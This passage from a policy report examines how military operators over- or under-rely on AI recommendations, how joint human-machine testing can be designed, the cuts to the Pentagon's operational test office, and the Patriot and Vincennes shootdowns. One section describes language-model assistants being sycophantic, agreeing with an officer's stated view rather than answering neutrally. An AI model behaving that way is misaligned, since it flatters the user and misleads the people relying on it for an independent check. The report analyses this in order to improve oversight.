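This contrast may arise because a reader can check a written argument line by line against the question and spot a bad step, whereas a viewer given a sentence about a visual pattern still has to work out the pattern. If so, a written explanation should help a staff officer check whether a movement plan respects a curfew more than it helps an analyst identify a blurred aircraft. Explanations also seem to help when they concern the machine's weak points. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which showing where and why an AI might fail improved reliance more than a generic account of its reasoning did. Such information can also reduce aversion to the machine. In an older experiment summarised in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), people who saw an aid make errors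 came to distrust even a reliable aid, unless they learned why it might err.

In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that generative AI improved human performance more in experiments where it gave explanations. This differs from their 2024 result, perhaps because language models write explanations that people can use. But the comparison is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

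Longer text takes more time to read. The closest evidence from serving personnel is the Israeli finding that more detailed information closed the gap in strike approvals between software and human sources. That finding does not show whether the detail helped anyone spot bad recommendations.

### Making the operator think first

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think a case through. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses for this purpose. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

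In the *update* design, people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion. In the *wait* design, people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. In the *on demand* design, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, and one of them also saw a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. A third comparison group worked without AI.

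When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using a forcing design. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, agreement with wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

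Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. People identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. By the team-accuracy formula, this implies that their accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The designs seem to have reduced some over-reliance but increased under-reliance. That could still help a unit that expects decoys, since the trade-off is beneficial when the machine fails more often than usual.

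The puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues suggests a similar drawback. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after answering first, they were right only 49.8% of the time with its help. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%. Like some of the doctors who judged first, they seem to have anchored on their own answers.

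Some designs slow the analyst more than others. A 30-second wait on each of 300 satellite images adds two and a half hours to a shift. Analysts who must answer before seeing the model's boxes have to search every image unaided, which uses up much of the time the software was meant to save. But this is the only one of the three designs that makes them look for aircraft the model has missed. A unit could keep some of that benefit by hiding the boxes on a random tenth of the images.

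People also dislike being slowed down. Buçinca's participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the participants who liked or trusted a system most tended to do worse when it was wrong. A unit that chose its software by operator preference could therefore end up with the version that helps operators catch the fewest errors. On the full task, forcing significantly improved results under wrong advice only for people who enjoy demanding mental work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can raise mental load and reduce performance, which matters for an operator who is already busy.

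The cadet study by Kahn and colleagues comes close to a military test of having people answer before they see the machine's advice. But it had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order helped.

### Showing the alternatives

An analyst who sees only "bomber, 52%" can't tell whether the other 48% belongs to one alternative or is spread over twenty. Adding the runner-up, as in "bomber 52%, transport 46%", shows the analyst which two aircraft to compare and that the model can hardly separate them. The addition takes little space and perhaps a few seconds of the analyst's time.

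Cohen and colleagues found mixed results for a display that shows a probability for every option. On the visual puzzles, people with this display corrected the most errors and rated it clearest, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer. On the logic questions, they corrected somewhat more errors than the answer-only group but accepted fewer right answers, and their accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 48.5% for the answer-only group. Listing alternatives seems to make people more willing to depart from the first answer, whether it is right or wrong. It is likely to help most where the operator has some way to choose between the options, such as a second image or a flight schedule.

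### Splitting cases between machine and human

In all these designs a person reviews every case. Another option is to automate the cases where the machine's confidence is high and pass the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements as true or false. They were paid for accuracy and given a link to a web search, and they saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, one of the best language models in mid-2024.

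When the model rated a statement 50% likely to be true, people were right 62% of the time, so they added information it lacked. When it rated a statement above 69% or below 33%, people overruled it too often and did worse than if they had copied its answer. They also made less effort when the model was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

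This under-response seems to conflict with the over-reliance that Buçinca's team found, but the set-ups differed. The fact-checkers knew that the probabilities were calibrated, could search for evidence, and learned the right answer after every statement. The researchers traced the under-response mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. They estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while weighting the AI correctly would add only 0.1. Some of the same researchers had found the opposite in professional radiologists, who judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. Experienced image analysts might resemble the radiologists more than they resemble the public.

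In the second stage, new participants worked under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its advice | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

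Splitting the cases was better than using the model alone, which would have scored 73.3%, or having people review everything. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases added almost nothing. Splitting also cut human time from about 45 seconds per statement to 20, averaged over all statements, whereas most other remedies add time.

People have less to contribute as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people would affect the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, if they behaved as they had in 2024. With web access, the model alone judged 86.4% of statements correctly. The best division of work would send 13.9% of statements to people and raise accuracy to 86.7%, while human review of every statement would lower it to 83.0%. They did not test these predictions on new participants.

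Other evidence also supports dividing the work between people and AI, but it is limited. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and the average gain in those three could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour had better results, though again this doesn't show that the division caused them.

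An army could not copy the fact-checking rule directly. The rule let the machine decide statements rated 70% likely to be true because people did no better on them, even though three in ten were false. An army would also have to set the cut-offs according to the harm each kind of error does, as with an alert threshold. Above all, dividing cases between machine and analyst depends on the model's calibration. Engineers can recalibrate for slow changes, but an enemy who builds a convincing decoy makes the model confidently wrong, and no analyst would see those cases.

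Splitting the work between software and people is easier to defend where a mistake does little harm and someone can still find it. Software might discard images of empty sea while analysts check a random sample of the discards. A 2% sample of 10,000 discarded images would give them 200 to check. Agarwal's participants were members of the public judging neutral facts, so a trial would have to establish whether military analysts would see similar savings.

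### Language-model assistants

Staff officers increasingly put questions to a language model instead of reading boxes and scores. Suppose an officer asks the model whether a bridge on the planned route can carry tanks. The model replies in a clear paragraph that the limit is 70 tonnes, when the engineers' report gives 40. Nothing in the wording looks wrong, and the answer may come without a score.

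People find such errors hard to detect. Even in the best condition of the logic experiment, with explanations from ChatGPT-5, participants left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations raised confidence in a language model's answers without helping people tell right from wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel*, which studied people answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the quality of the explanation substantially changed this effect. Asking an assistant to add "I am 80% sure" may therefore do little if the surrounding text is persuasive.

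Shorter answers with a link to the passage behind each claim would at least make checking easy. The officer could open the engineers' report and see "40 tonnes" in seconds. The linked passage may not support the claim, so the links help only if people open them.

Language models can also be *sycophantic*, meaning they tend to agree with the view a user has expressed. An officer who asks "the northern bridge is fine for tanks, isn't it?" may get a yes that a neutral question would not have produced. This makes a second opinion less useful. Suppose an analyst labels aircraft as bombers or transports and is right 70% of the time, and an independent assistant is right 80% of the time. They are both right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so when they agree they are right about 90% of the time (56 of 62 cases). If the assistant merely repeats the analyst's view, they always agree but are right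 only 70% of the time, and the agreement looks the same to the analyst in either case.

Sycophancy also complicates the advice that analysts form an opinion before seeing the machine's answer. Doing so still protects them from anchoring, but typing that opinion into the assistant may bias the reply. The interface could record the analyst's answer where the model can't read it and send the model a neutral question. Cohen and colleagues' experiments don't show how well people detect sycophancy, because the model's answers did not depend on what the participant thought. To measure detection, researchers could ask the same assistant a question with a right opinion, a wrong opinion or no opinion attached, and count how often officers accept the wrong replies.

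## How can people and machine be tested together before fielding?

Most of the people who tried these designs were volunteers sorting statements, choosing ingredients or solving puzzles, but an armed force about to field a system needs to know what its own operators will do with it. Testers can work towards an answer in stages, running the model alone on stored data, then inside the complete system, then with operators in a simulator, and finally with an ordinary unit in a field trial. The later stages show more of the operator's behaviour, but each case costs more and testers have less control over when the machine goes wrong.

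Suppose an air base is buying counter-drone software. The software tracks small aircraft by radar and camera, labels each one "friendly" or "hostile", and recommends jamming the hostile ones. An operator accepts or rejects each label.

### From stored data to a field trial

Testers run the model on stored recordings to measure how often it mislabels drones and which ones it mislabels. No operator takes part, so the results don't directly measure over-reliance, but they give testers real model mistakes to show operators later. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately, because a learned model can fail abruptly between the points that a conventional test plan covers. Testers can look for these failures by using each result to choose the next input.

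Testing on stored data can be fast. One developer's work on Project Maven cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the committee's report for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). But the tools the committee saw checked a model's accuracy in isolation, mostly for computer vision. A rushed programme could therefore collect thousands of test results on the model before it has any on the operator.

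Testers then connect the model to the base's radar, cameras, network and screens. Components that worked alone can behave differently together, so the guidebook recommends adding them gradually and testing often. This stage also shows what the operator will see and when. Nobody can check a "hostile" label against the flight schedule if it appears only four seconds before a drone reaches the fence. Even if it appears 40 seconds before, only a test with operators can show whether they use the time.

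In a simulator, testers know what every drone is, and they can repeat the same attack with different crews and plant errors without endangering anyone. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, argue that a simulator's realism should suit the question being tested, and that a rudimentary physical setting may be enough to evaluate how people and AI work together. Dots on a map could show whether operators consult the flight schedule, but not whether they can recognise a friendly drone in a blurred camera image. Razin and Alexander also want testers to measure how far operators trust the simulation itself. An operator who treats it as a game may jam a doubtful track that he would leave alone on duty.

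Some researchers would simulate the operator too. *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a January 2021 workshop held by the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), recommends "digital twins" of operators for exploring rare or dangerous situations cheaply, though never as a complete replacement for real operators. A simulated operator could show that three simultaneous attacks leave one person too little time, but not how often real operators follow a wrong label, because its programmers have to supply that number.

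Operational testing measures whether a system can accomplish its mission in its intended environment when representative personnel use it. At the air base, the ordinary night crew would run the counter-drone system under their usual sergeant, with the usual radios and interruptions. Testers might discover things a simulator may leave out, such as an alarm the crew has muted or a flight schedule nobody opens because it is on another computer. However, a field trial contains few machine errors, and the crew knows they are being watched.

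Field trials also cover only a small part of what a system will meet in service. Before the 2003 Iraq war, tests of the Patriot air-defence system included a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths, according to Razin and Alexander. Friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the war. If a test of 300 flights produces no misidentifications, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of flights), or 200 misidentifications in 20,000 flights. This calculation assumes that the test flights resemble the real ones, but many of the wartime sorties had features absent from the tests.

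The Air Force has traditionally finished developmental testing of an aircraft, which checks it against its technical specification, before starting operational testing. An aircraft that failed the operational tests went back to the engineers. The National Academies committee found no clear line between the two phases for AI, whose developers keep retraining the model. Testers can involve operators before anyone has trained a model by giving a crew a mock-up of the counter-drone screen while an engineer types the labels. The crew's behaviour would show whether the planned job is feasible, but not how they would respond to the real model's mistakes.

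### What testers can measure

The most direct measures of reliance are the share of right labels that operators accept and the share of wrong labels that they follow. Testers need both, because operators who rejected every label would never follow a wrong one. The share of wrong labels followed can overstate the software's influence, since operators might make some of the same errors without it. Suppose operators follow 30% of the software's wrong "hostile" labels, while a similar group without the software calls the same drones hostile 20% of the time. The software accounts for about ten percentage points of the error, and the drones' appearance may explain the rest.

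Testers could do without a second group by asking each operator for an answer before showing the label. But answering first changes how people treat the advice, so the test becomes a trial of a different design. A separate group avoids this problem but needs more operators.

**Time to detect a machine error** matters when the operator has seconds to act. Suppose ten operators each face a mislabelled drone approaching a fence in a five-minute run. Six notice the error after an average of 40 seconds, and four never notice. That average leaves out the four worst results. Counting those as five minutes each raises it to 144 seconds, which is still too low because the four would have needed longer. A more useful measure is how many operators noticed before the drone would have reached the fence. Testers also have to decide when to start timing, since an operator cannot detect an error until evidence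 of it is available.

To measure situation awareness, testers can pause the simulation, blank the screens and ask operators where each drone is, which way it is heading and what it will probably do next. The answers are better evidence than operators' own ratings, because operators don't know which drones they have missed. However, the pauses interrupt the task, and operators who expect questions may watch the map more carefully than they would on duty. In a live exercise, which is hard to pause, testers can ask questions over the radio instead, but answering adds to the workload they are trying to observe.

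Operators use workload scales to rate how demanding the job was. A common one, the NASA Task Load Index, covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. A low score is ambiguous, because the software may have made the work easier or the operator may have stopped checking its output. A single rating after a two-hour watch also blends long quiet periods with a frantic three minutes when most of the errors could occur.

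Researchers have proposed more than 60 questionnaires to measure trust in automation, robots and computers, and Razin and Alexander report that their proven reliability and validity vary widely. A short questionnaire can show whether operators trust a system and is practical to repeat during a task. A longer one can help show why, for example by separating doubts about the software's competence from doubts about whether it serves the operator's goals, but too many questions tire people and lower the quality of their answers.

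Even with a good questionnaire, the trust people report is a poor measure of how much they rely on a system. Questionnaires capture only what people are conscious of, and information overload can force an operator to rely on a system without trusting it. Razin and Alexander cite research by Holbrook and colleagues (2023) on simulated emergencies, in which people followed robots out of buildings after seeing them make serious mistakes. In some experiments, people followed a robot they neither trusted nor believed competent.

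Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with records of behaviour and, where possible, physiological measures. Testers have reason not to treat high trust as a success, because a vendor benefits from raising trust even when it is unwarranted.

Measuring "trustworthiness" can leave the same gap. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes a metric for the Pentagon's developmental-test office based on checklists of development choices, such as whether end users helped write the requirements and whether users can report a bad recommendation. Testers could use the answers to plan trials, but operators could still follow most of the wrong labels from a system that satisfies every item.

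### How many machine errors does a test need?

If the counter-drone software mislabels 2% of tracks, a trial of 500 tracks will contain about 10 wrong labels, and could easily contain as few as 4 or as many as 17. Suppose there are 10 and operators follow 3 of them. The observed rate of over-reliance is 30%, but so few cases leave great uncertainty. One standard way to express it is the Wilson interval. For an observed proportion *p* in *n* independent cases, its limits are

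[*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The trial therefore cannot distinguish operators who catch almost nine errors in ten from operators who miss most of them. The same trial contains 490 right labels, enough to measure how often operators accept good advice to within about two percentage points. A test report could easily give the precise figure prominence and leave out the vague one.

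Testers can *seed* errors, or plant them on purpose. If 100 of the 500 labels are wrong and operators follow 30 of them, the interval for how often operators follow wrong labels narrows to about 22% to 40%. But one label in five is now wrong instead of one in fifty. Operators will probably notice and check more carefully than they would in service, so the result may not reflect how they behave there. To get 100 errors at the natural rate, testers would need 5,000 tracks, or about 42 hours of operator time at 30 seconds per track.

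The calculation also assumes that every response is independent, which repeated responses from one person are not. A careless operator may follow most of the wrong labels and a suspicious one hardly any. A common correction divides the number of cases by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of errors each operator faces and *ρ* is the correlation between two responses by the same operator. The table divides 100 errors among different numbers of operators, assuming a correlation of 0.2 and an observed rate of 30%.

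| Operators | Errors shown to each | Equivalent independent cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 21 | 15–51% |
| 20 | 5 | 56 | 20–43% |
| 50 | 2 | 83 | 21–41% |

Five operators who face 20 errors each provide little more information than 21 people who face one each. Fifty operators could each work through 100 tracks in 50 minutes, with two wrong labels at the natural rate of 2%. This reduces both problems without adding to the total operator time, but it requires 50 qualified operators, and a small specialist force may not have them. A 50-minute session is long enough for the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found after about 20 minutes, but not for habits that take months to form.

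Testers should vary the mislabelled drones between operators, because if everyone sees the same two, the result may depend on those two drones. Planted labels that are obviously wrong would make operators look more alert than they are, so the software's real mistakes from the stored recordings are better. Some of these should be drones that the software failed to mark, so that the test measures omission errors as well as commission errors.

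Comparing two designs takes still more data. Suppose a new display reduces over-reliance from 30% to 20%. Testers would need about 290 independent errors with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At a natural error rate of 2%, that means nearly 15,000 tracks per display, which few field trials could supply. A more practical plan is to compare the displays in a simulator with planted errors, then use the field trial to look for signs that crews behave differently there. Planting errors is also safer in a simulator, because an operator misled in a live trial might jam a real friendly drone.

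### What official guidance asks for

The 2025 guidebook summarises a framework for human-systems integration from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The framework names 13 concepts and suggests what testers should do about each. The following seven are most relevant to how operators use the output.

| Concept | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| Mental models | Evaluate how well operators can predict the system's behaviour |
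| Boundary awareness | Evaluate what operators know about its limitations |
| Situation awareness | Use measures beyond operators' own reports |
| Interpretability | Measure whether operators understand the information during realistic spikes in workload |
| Trust and reliance | Measure trust in different conditions and compare it with system performance |
| Emergence | Allow free play and follow up any unexpected behaviour |
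| Training quality | Assess training on representative personnel |

The last item excludes engineers, contractors and hand-picked ("golden") crews. The guidebook also warns testers not to commit to measuring situation awareness unless they will have adequate resources. CDAO found no ready-made measures for explanations or emergent behaviour.

The guidebook treats trust as calibrated when operators' reliance matches the system's performance. Testers could apply this standard too loosely by comparing only overall rates. If the software is right 90% of the time, an operator who accepts 90% of its labels at random would seem well calibrated, yet would accept about 90% of the wrong labels. Testers could catch this by separately measuring how often operators accept right labels and wrong ones.

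Measures of human-machine teaming are still incomplete. The Department of Defense guidebook groups candidate measures under three headings: what the team members know about the situation, how they cooperate, and whether they have enough resources, including attention. In one of its examples, a person and an AI-managed sensor watch a large area together. Testers would need to establish which of them watches each part, whether that division changes, and who decides to change it. If the person expects the sensor to cover the northern edge and the AI leaves it to the person, the team could miss an intruder even though both perform their own tasks well.

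The guidebook advises against judging such teams by outcomes alone, because tests cover too few situations. Testers should also find out whether decisions had valid reasons and where people's attention was. An operator at the air base might reject a wrong "hostile" label only because a colleague happened to mention the returning drone. The outcome is right, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the colleague were away. The guidebook's pages on human-systems integration and teaming don't specify how many machine errors each operator should face.

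In 2023, the National Academies reported that the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) had not yet issued formal department-wide guidance on testing AI. An official from that office acknowledged to the committee that its established test designs were insufficient and asked how much testing is enough. The committee suggested that the Air Force use CDAO's frameworks in the meantime. It also endorsed a short operational test before units receive a substantial update to any mission- or safety-critical system. The 2025 guidebook brings CDAO's frameworks to developmental testers across the department. This helps them decide what to examine but does not settle how much testing is enough.

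ARLIS had made many of the same points two years before the committee. It recommended testing the person and the machine as one system, under conditions that match those of use, and throughout the life cycle. It also recommended measuring what matters instead of what is easy to measure. Speed and precision are easy to measure, while usability and flexibility are hard to quantify but may decide whether operators use the software at all. Its report gives the example of tools that DARPA funded to automate the planning of air operations. The programme they were meant for did not adopt them, and anecdotally, operators did not understand or trust the plans. The 2025 DASH trials scored how viable machine-made plans were, which would not by itself reveal this kind of failure.

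The three documents agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they draw on overlapping groups of specialists and none of them tests its own advice. ARLIS's panellists, for instance, included the chief scientist of DOT&E. The documents' main recommendation, to test with real operators, doesn't depend on this agreement because it follows from the arithmetic of team accuracy. It remains unproven whether programmes that follow the rest of the advice find more operator errors before fielding than programmes that do not.

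### Who can oversee such tests?

Tests with operators need people to design them, run them and question the results. Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over weapons that performed badly, to provide an independent check on operational testing. The office reviews how the services test major systems and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational test office. He wrote in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that affected the department's ability to field the best systems quickly. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).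 The memo limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it previously had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel.

The office has since recovered some of the civilian posts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed the authorised positions in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). They total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. That is about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts, almost six just after and nearly four with the posts authorised by January 2026. These ratios are rough because the posts include administrative staff and some programmes need far more attention than others.

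GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The officers who assess individual programmes told the auditors they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also thought the loss of expertise made it more likely that units would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. These officers have an interest in the survival of their office, which had been cut, but they are also best placed to know what they no longer have time to check.

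The cuts also affected access to test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, managed the office's test data, and a stoppage on a support contract disrupted access for about two months. The institute also supplied some of the office's knowledge about testing operators. Razin worked at the institute and Alexander at DOT&E when they published their paper on measuring trust.

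Fast-track programmes may receive the least scrutiny. The Pentagon uses the "middle tier" route for rapid prototyping and fielding. As of February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on this route, according to GAO findings quoted in an August 2026 letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Some officers feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational testing. The letter also cites GAO's December 2025 finding that policies for the middle-tier and major-programme routes largely did not reflect the practice of involving testers early, which the guidebook had recommended ten months before.

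The letter's signatories, members of the congressional armed services committees, want the department to reverse the cuts. They put the number of civilian positions before the reorganisation at 126, but GAO's table lists 89. They point out that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to fulfil its duties, and argue that the department is not complying. In June 2026 GAO reported that the office was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress. By the end of July, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to Senator Warren's office, making it harder for outsiders to learn what earlier operational tests had found.

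## What have operators done with fielded systems?

Air-defence crews used highly automated weapons in combat decades before militaries used machine learning for targeting. Their systems ran conventional software, but the operator's job was similar, since the system labelled an object and a person had to decide whether to believe the label. Investigators also had better access to accidents involving these systems than anyone outside government has to current AI-assisted targeting.

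### Patriot, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading for the battery. The crew sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired, killing both airmen.

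The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces the wrong symbol to the software's criteria for recognising such missiles. The descending Tornado met these criteria, which were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, although the known Iraqi threat was much narrower. One criterion was the lack of a transponder reply, so the missing reply did not independently confirm the symbol. A single fault aboard the Tornado, probably in a power supply, helped produce the wrong symbol and removed evidence that could have contradicted it. The airmen may have had no cockpit warning of the fault.

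The crew had little else to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted transponder mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought a wider picture of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

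In the second incident, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In the third, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that these incidents generally involved a complex chain of failures and that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

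Real targets were rare, which made the crews' task harder, as it does for the launcher detector described earlier. During the 30-day campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they were also two of only 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, or 18%. A crew deciding whether to fire needs the rate per engagement. With 60 Patriot fire units deployed, the board estimated that batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, a failure rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two shootdowns.

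Hawley (2007) concluded in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the operators were showing automation bias. The general in charge of Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defence centre, had asked for help because he saw a lack of vigilance among operators and an "absolute trust in automation". In 2004, more than a year after the shootdowns, Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed knowledgeable people around the base, and observed training and operations. They looked for the origins of the problem rather than going through each crew's actions again. Their evidence is therefore stronger on the habits of Patriot units than on what the crew in Kuwait was thinking.

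*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. This is compatible with Hawley's account, because Patriot training taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, so an operator could follow every procedure and still rely on the software too much. Hawley warned against blaming the operators, who had largely done what the Army taught them. The Army also acknowledged, in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at following other air traffic.

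Requiring human approval would not have been enough to prevent these deaths. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. More control would have helped the crew in Kuwait only if they had also had more time or another source of information.

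### Iran Air 655, 1988

Writers often use the USS Vincennes as the counterexample to Patriot. In their account, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin share, a Navy crew trained to rely on human judgement overrode a machine that was right. The Navy's investigation supports Kahn and colleagues' claim that the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft as climbing, but not their claim that it had identified the aircraft as civilian.

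On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield. The ship's tapes recorded the aircraft's position, its transponder code and the buttons operators pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares this record with the crew's testimony. The table gives times in UTC and distances in nautical miles.

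| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 miles away at 900 feet | Started to track it |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, with transponder code 6760 | One operator announced a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used; another tagged the track "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement |
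| 06:52 | 9,200 feet at 22 miles | The captain held his fire at 20 miles, although he had permission to shoot |
| 06:53 | About 11,000 feet at 15 miles | An operator reported soon afterwards that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 12,370 feet at 12 miles, still climbing | The captain turned the firing key |

Two missiles hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people aboard.

Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so it did not identify the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that identifying aircraft types remained a matter for human judgement. The system had a transponder code of a kind that civilian aircraft use, but military aircraft can use such codes too. According to Crowe, the sensors gave no clear sign that the aircraft was *not* an F-14.

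The crew supplied the "F-14" label after an operator saw a military code on a separate transponder display and connected it with intelligence about Iranian F-14s. He had first aimed the equipment at the Bandar Abbas area, and it did not automatically follow the aircraft as it moved away. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from a military aircraft on the ground, though the investigators could not verify this. The code appeared only briefly, and the main system never registered it. Once a crew member had tagged the track, however, the commanders' large screen displayed "F-14" as part of the tactical picture, which made the crew's guess look like information from the system.

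The small readouts at the operators' consoles showed the aircraft climbing steadily while one operator repeatedly reported that it was descending, eventually shouting. The large screen could not show altitude in real time, so a commander had to look down at a console to check it. The officer advising the captain on air threats had such a readout directly in front of him but did not look at it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these people and considered them reliable.

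The captain, Will Rogers, relied on that officer and did not normally read the console himself. He was directing a gun battle, and one of his two guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. The crew had seven minutes between detecting the aircraft and the decision to fire, and Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of them. Operators were also missing messages on their own screens. For example, the officer at the air-defence console pressed "engage" four times while the system was prompting him to select a weapon.

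The crew acted on one stray reading and overlooked a correct one. None of this shows algorithm aversion, because nobody seems to have compared the readout with the spoken reports and decided the readout was wrong. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, favoured an explanation that the investigation's medical experts called "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening misperceive data that don't fit. This explanation resembles confirmation bias and is plausible, but the medical team arrived after the hearings had closed and was explaining the error in hindsight.

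Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of it may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably did not settle the decision, since the aircraft was approaching, had not answered any warning, and had taken off from a military airfield. He added that without the F-14 label the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". The crew's default suspicion came from task-force directives, which told ships to treat every track originating in Iran as an assumed enemy. Crist ordered the directives corrected.

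The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat, partly because of its course and the lack of military radar emissions, and some of his crew thought it was a civilian flight. But the aircraft was not heading for the Sides, which was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and had not been trading fire with the gunboats. His judgment shows that another reading of the aircraft was possible that morning, but not that a calmer crew on the Vincennes would have reached it.

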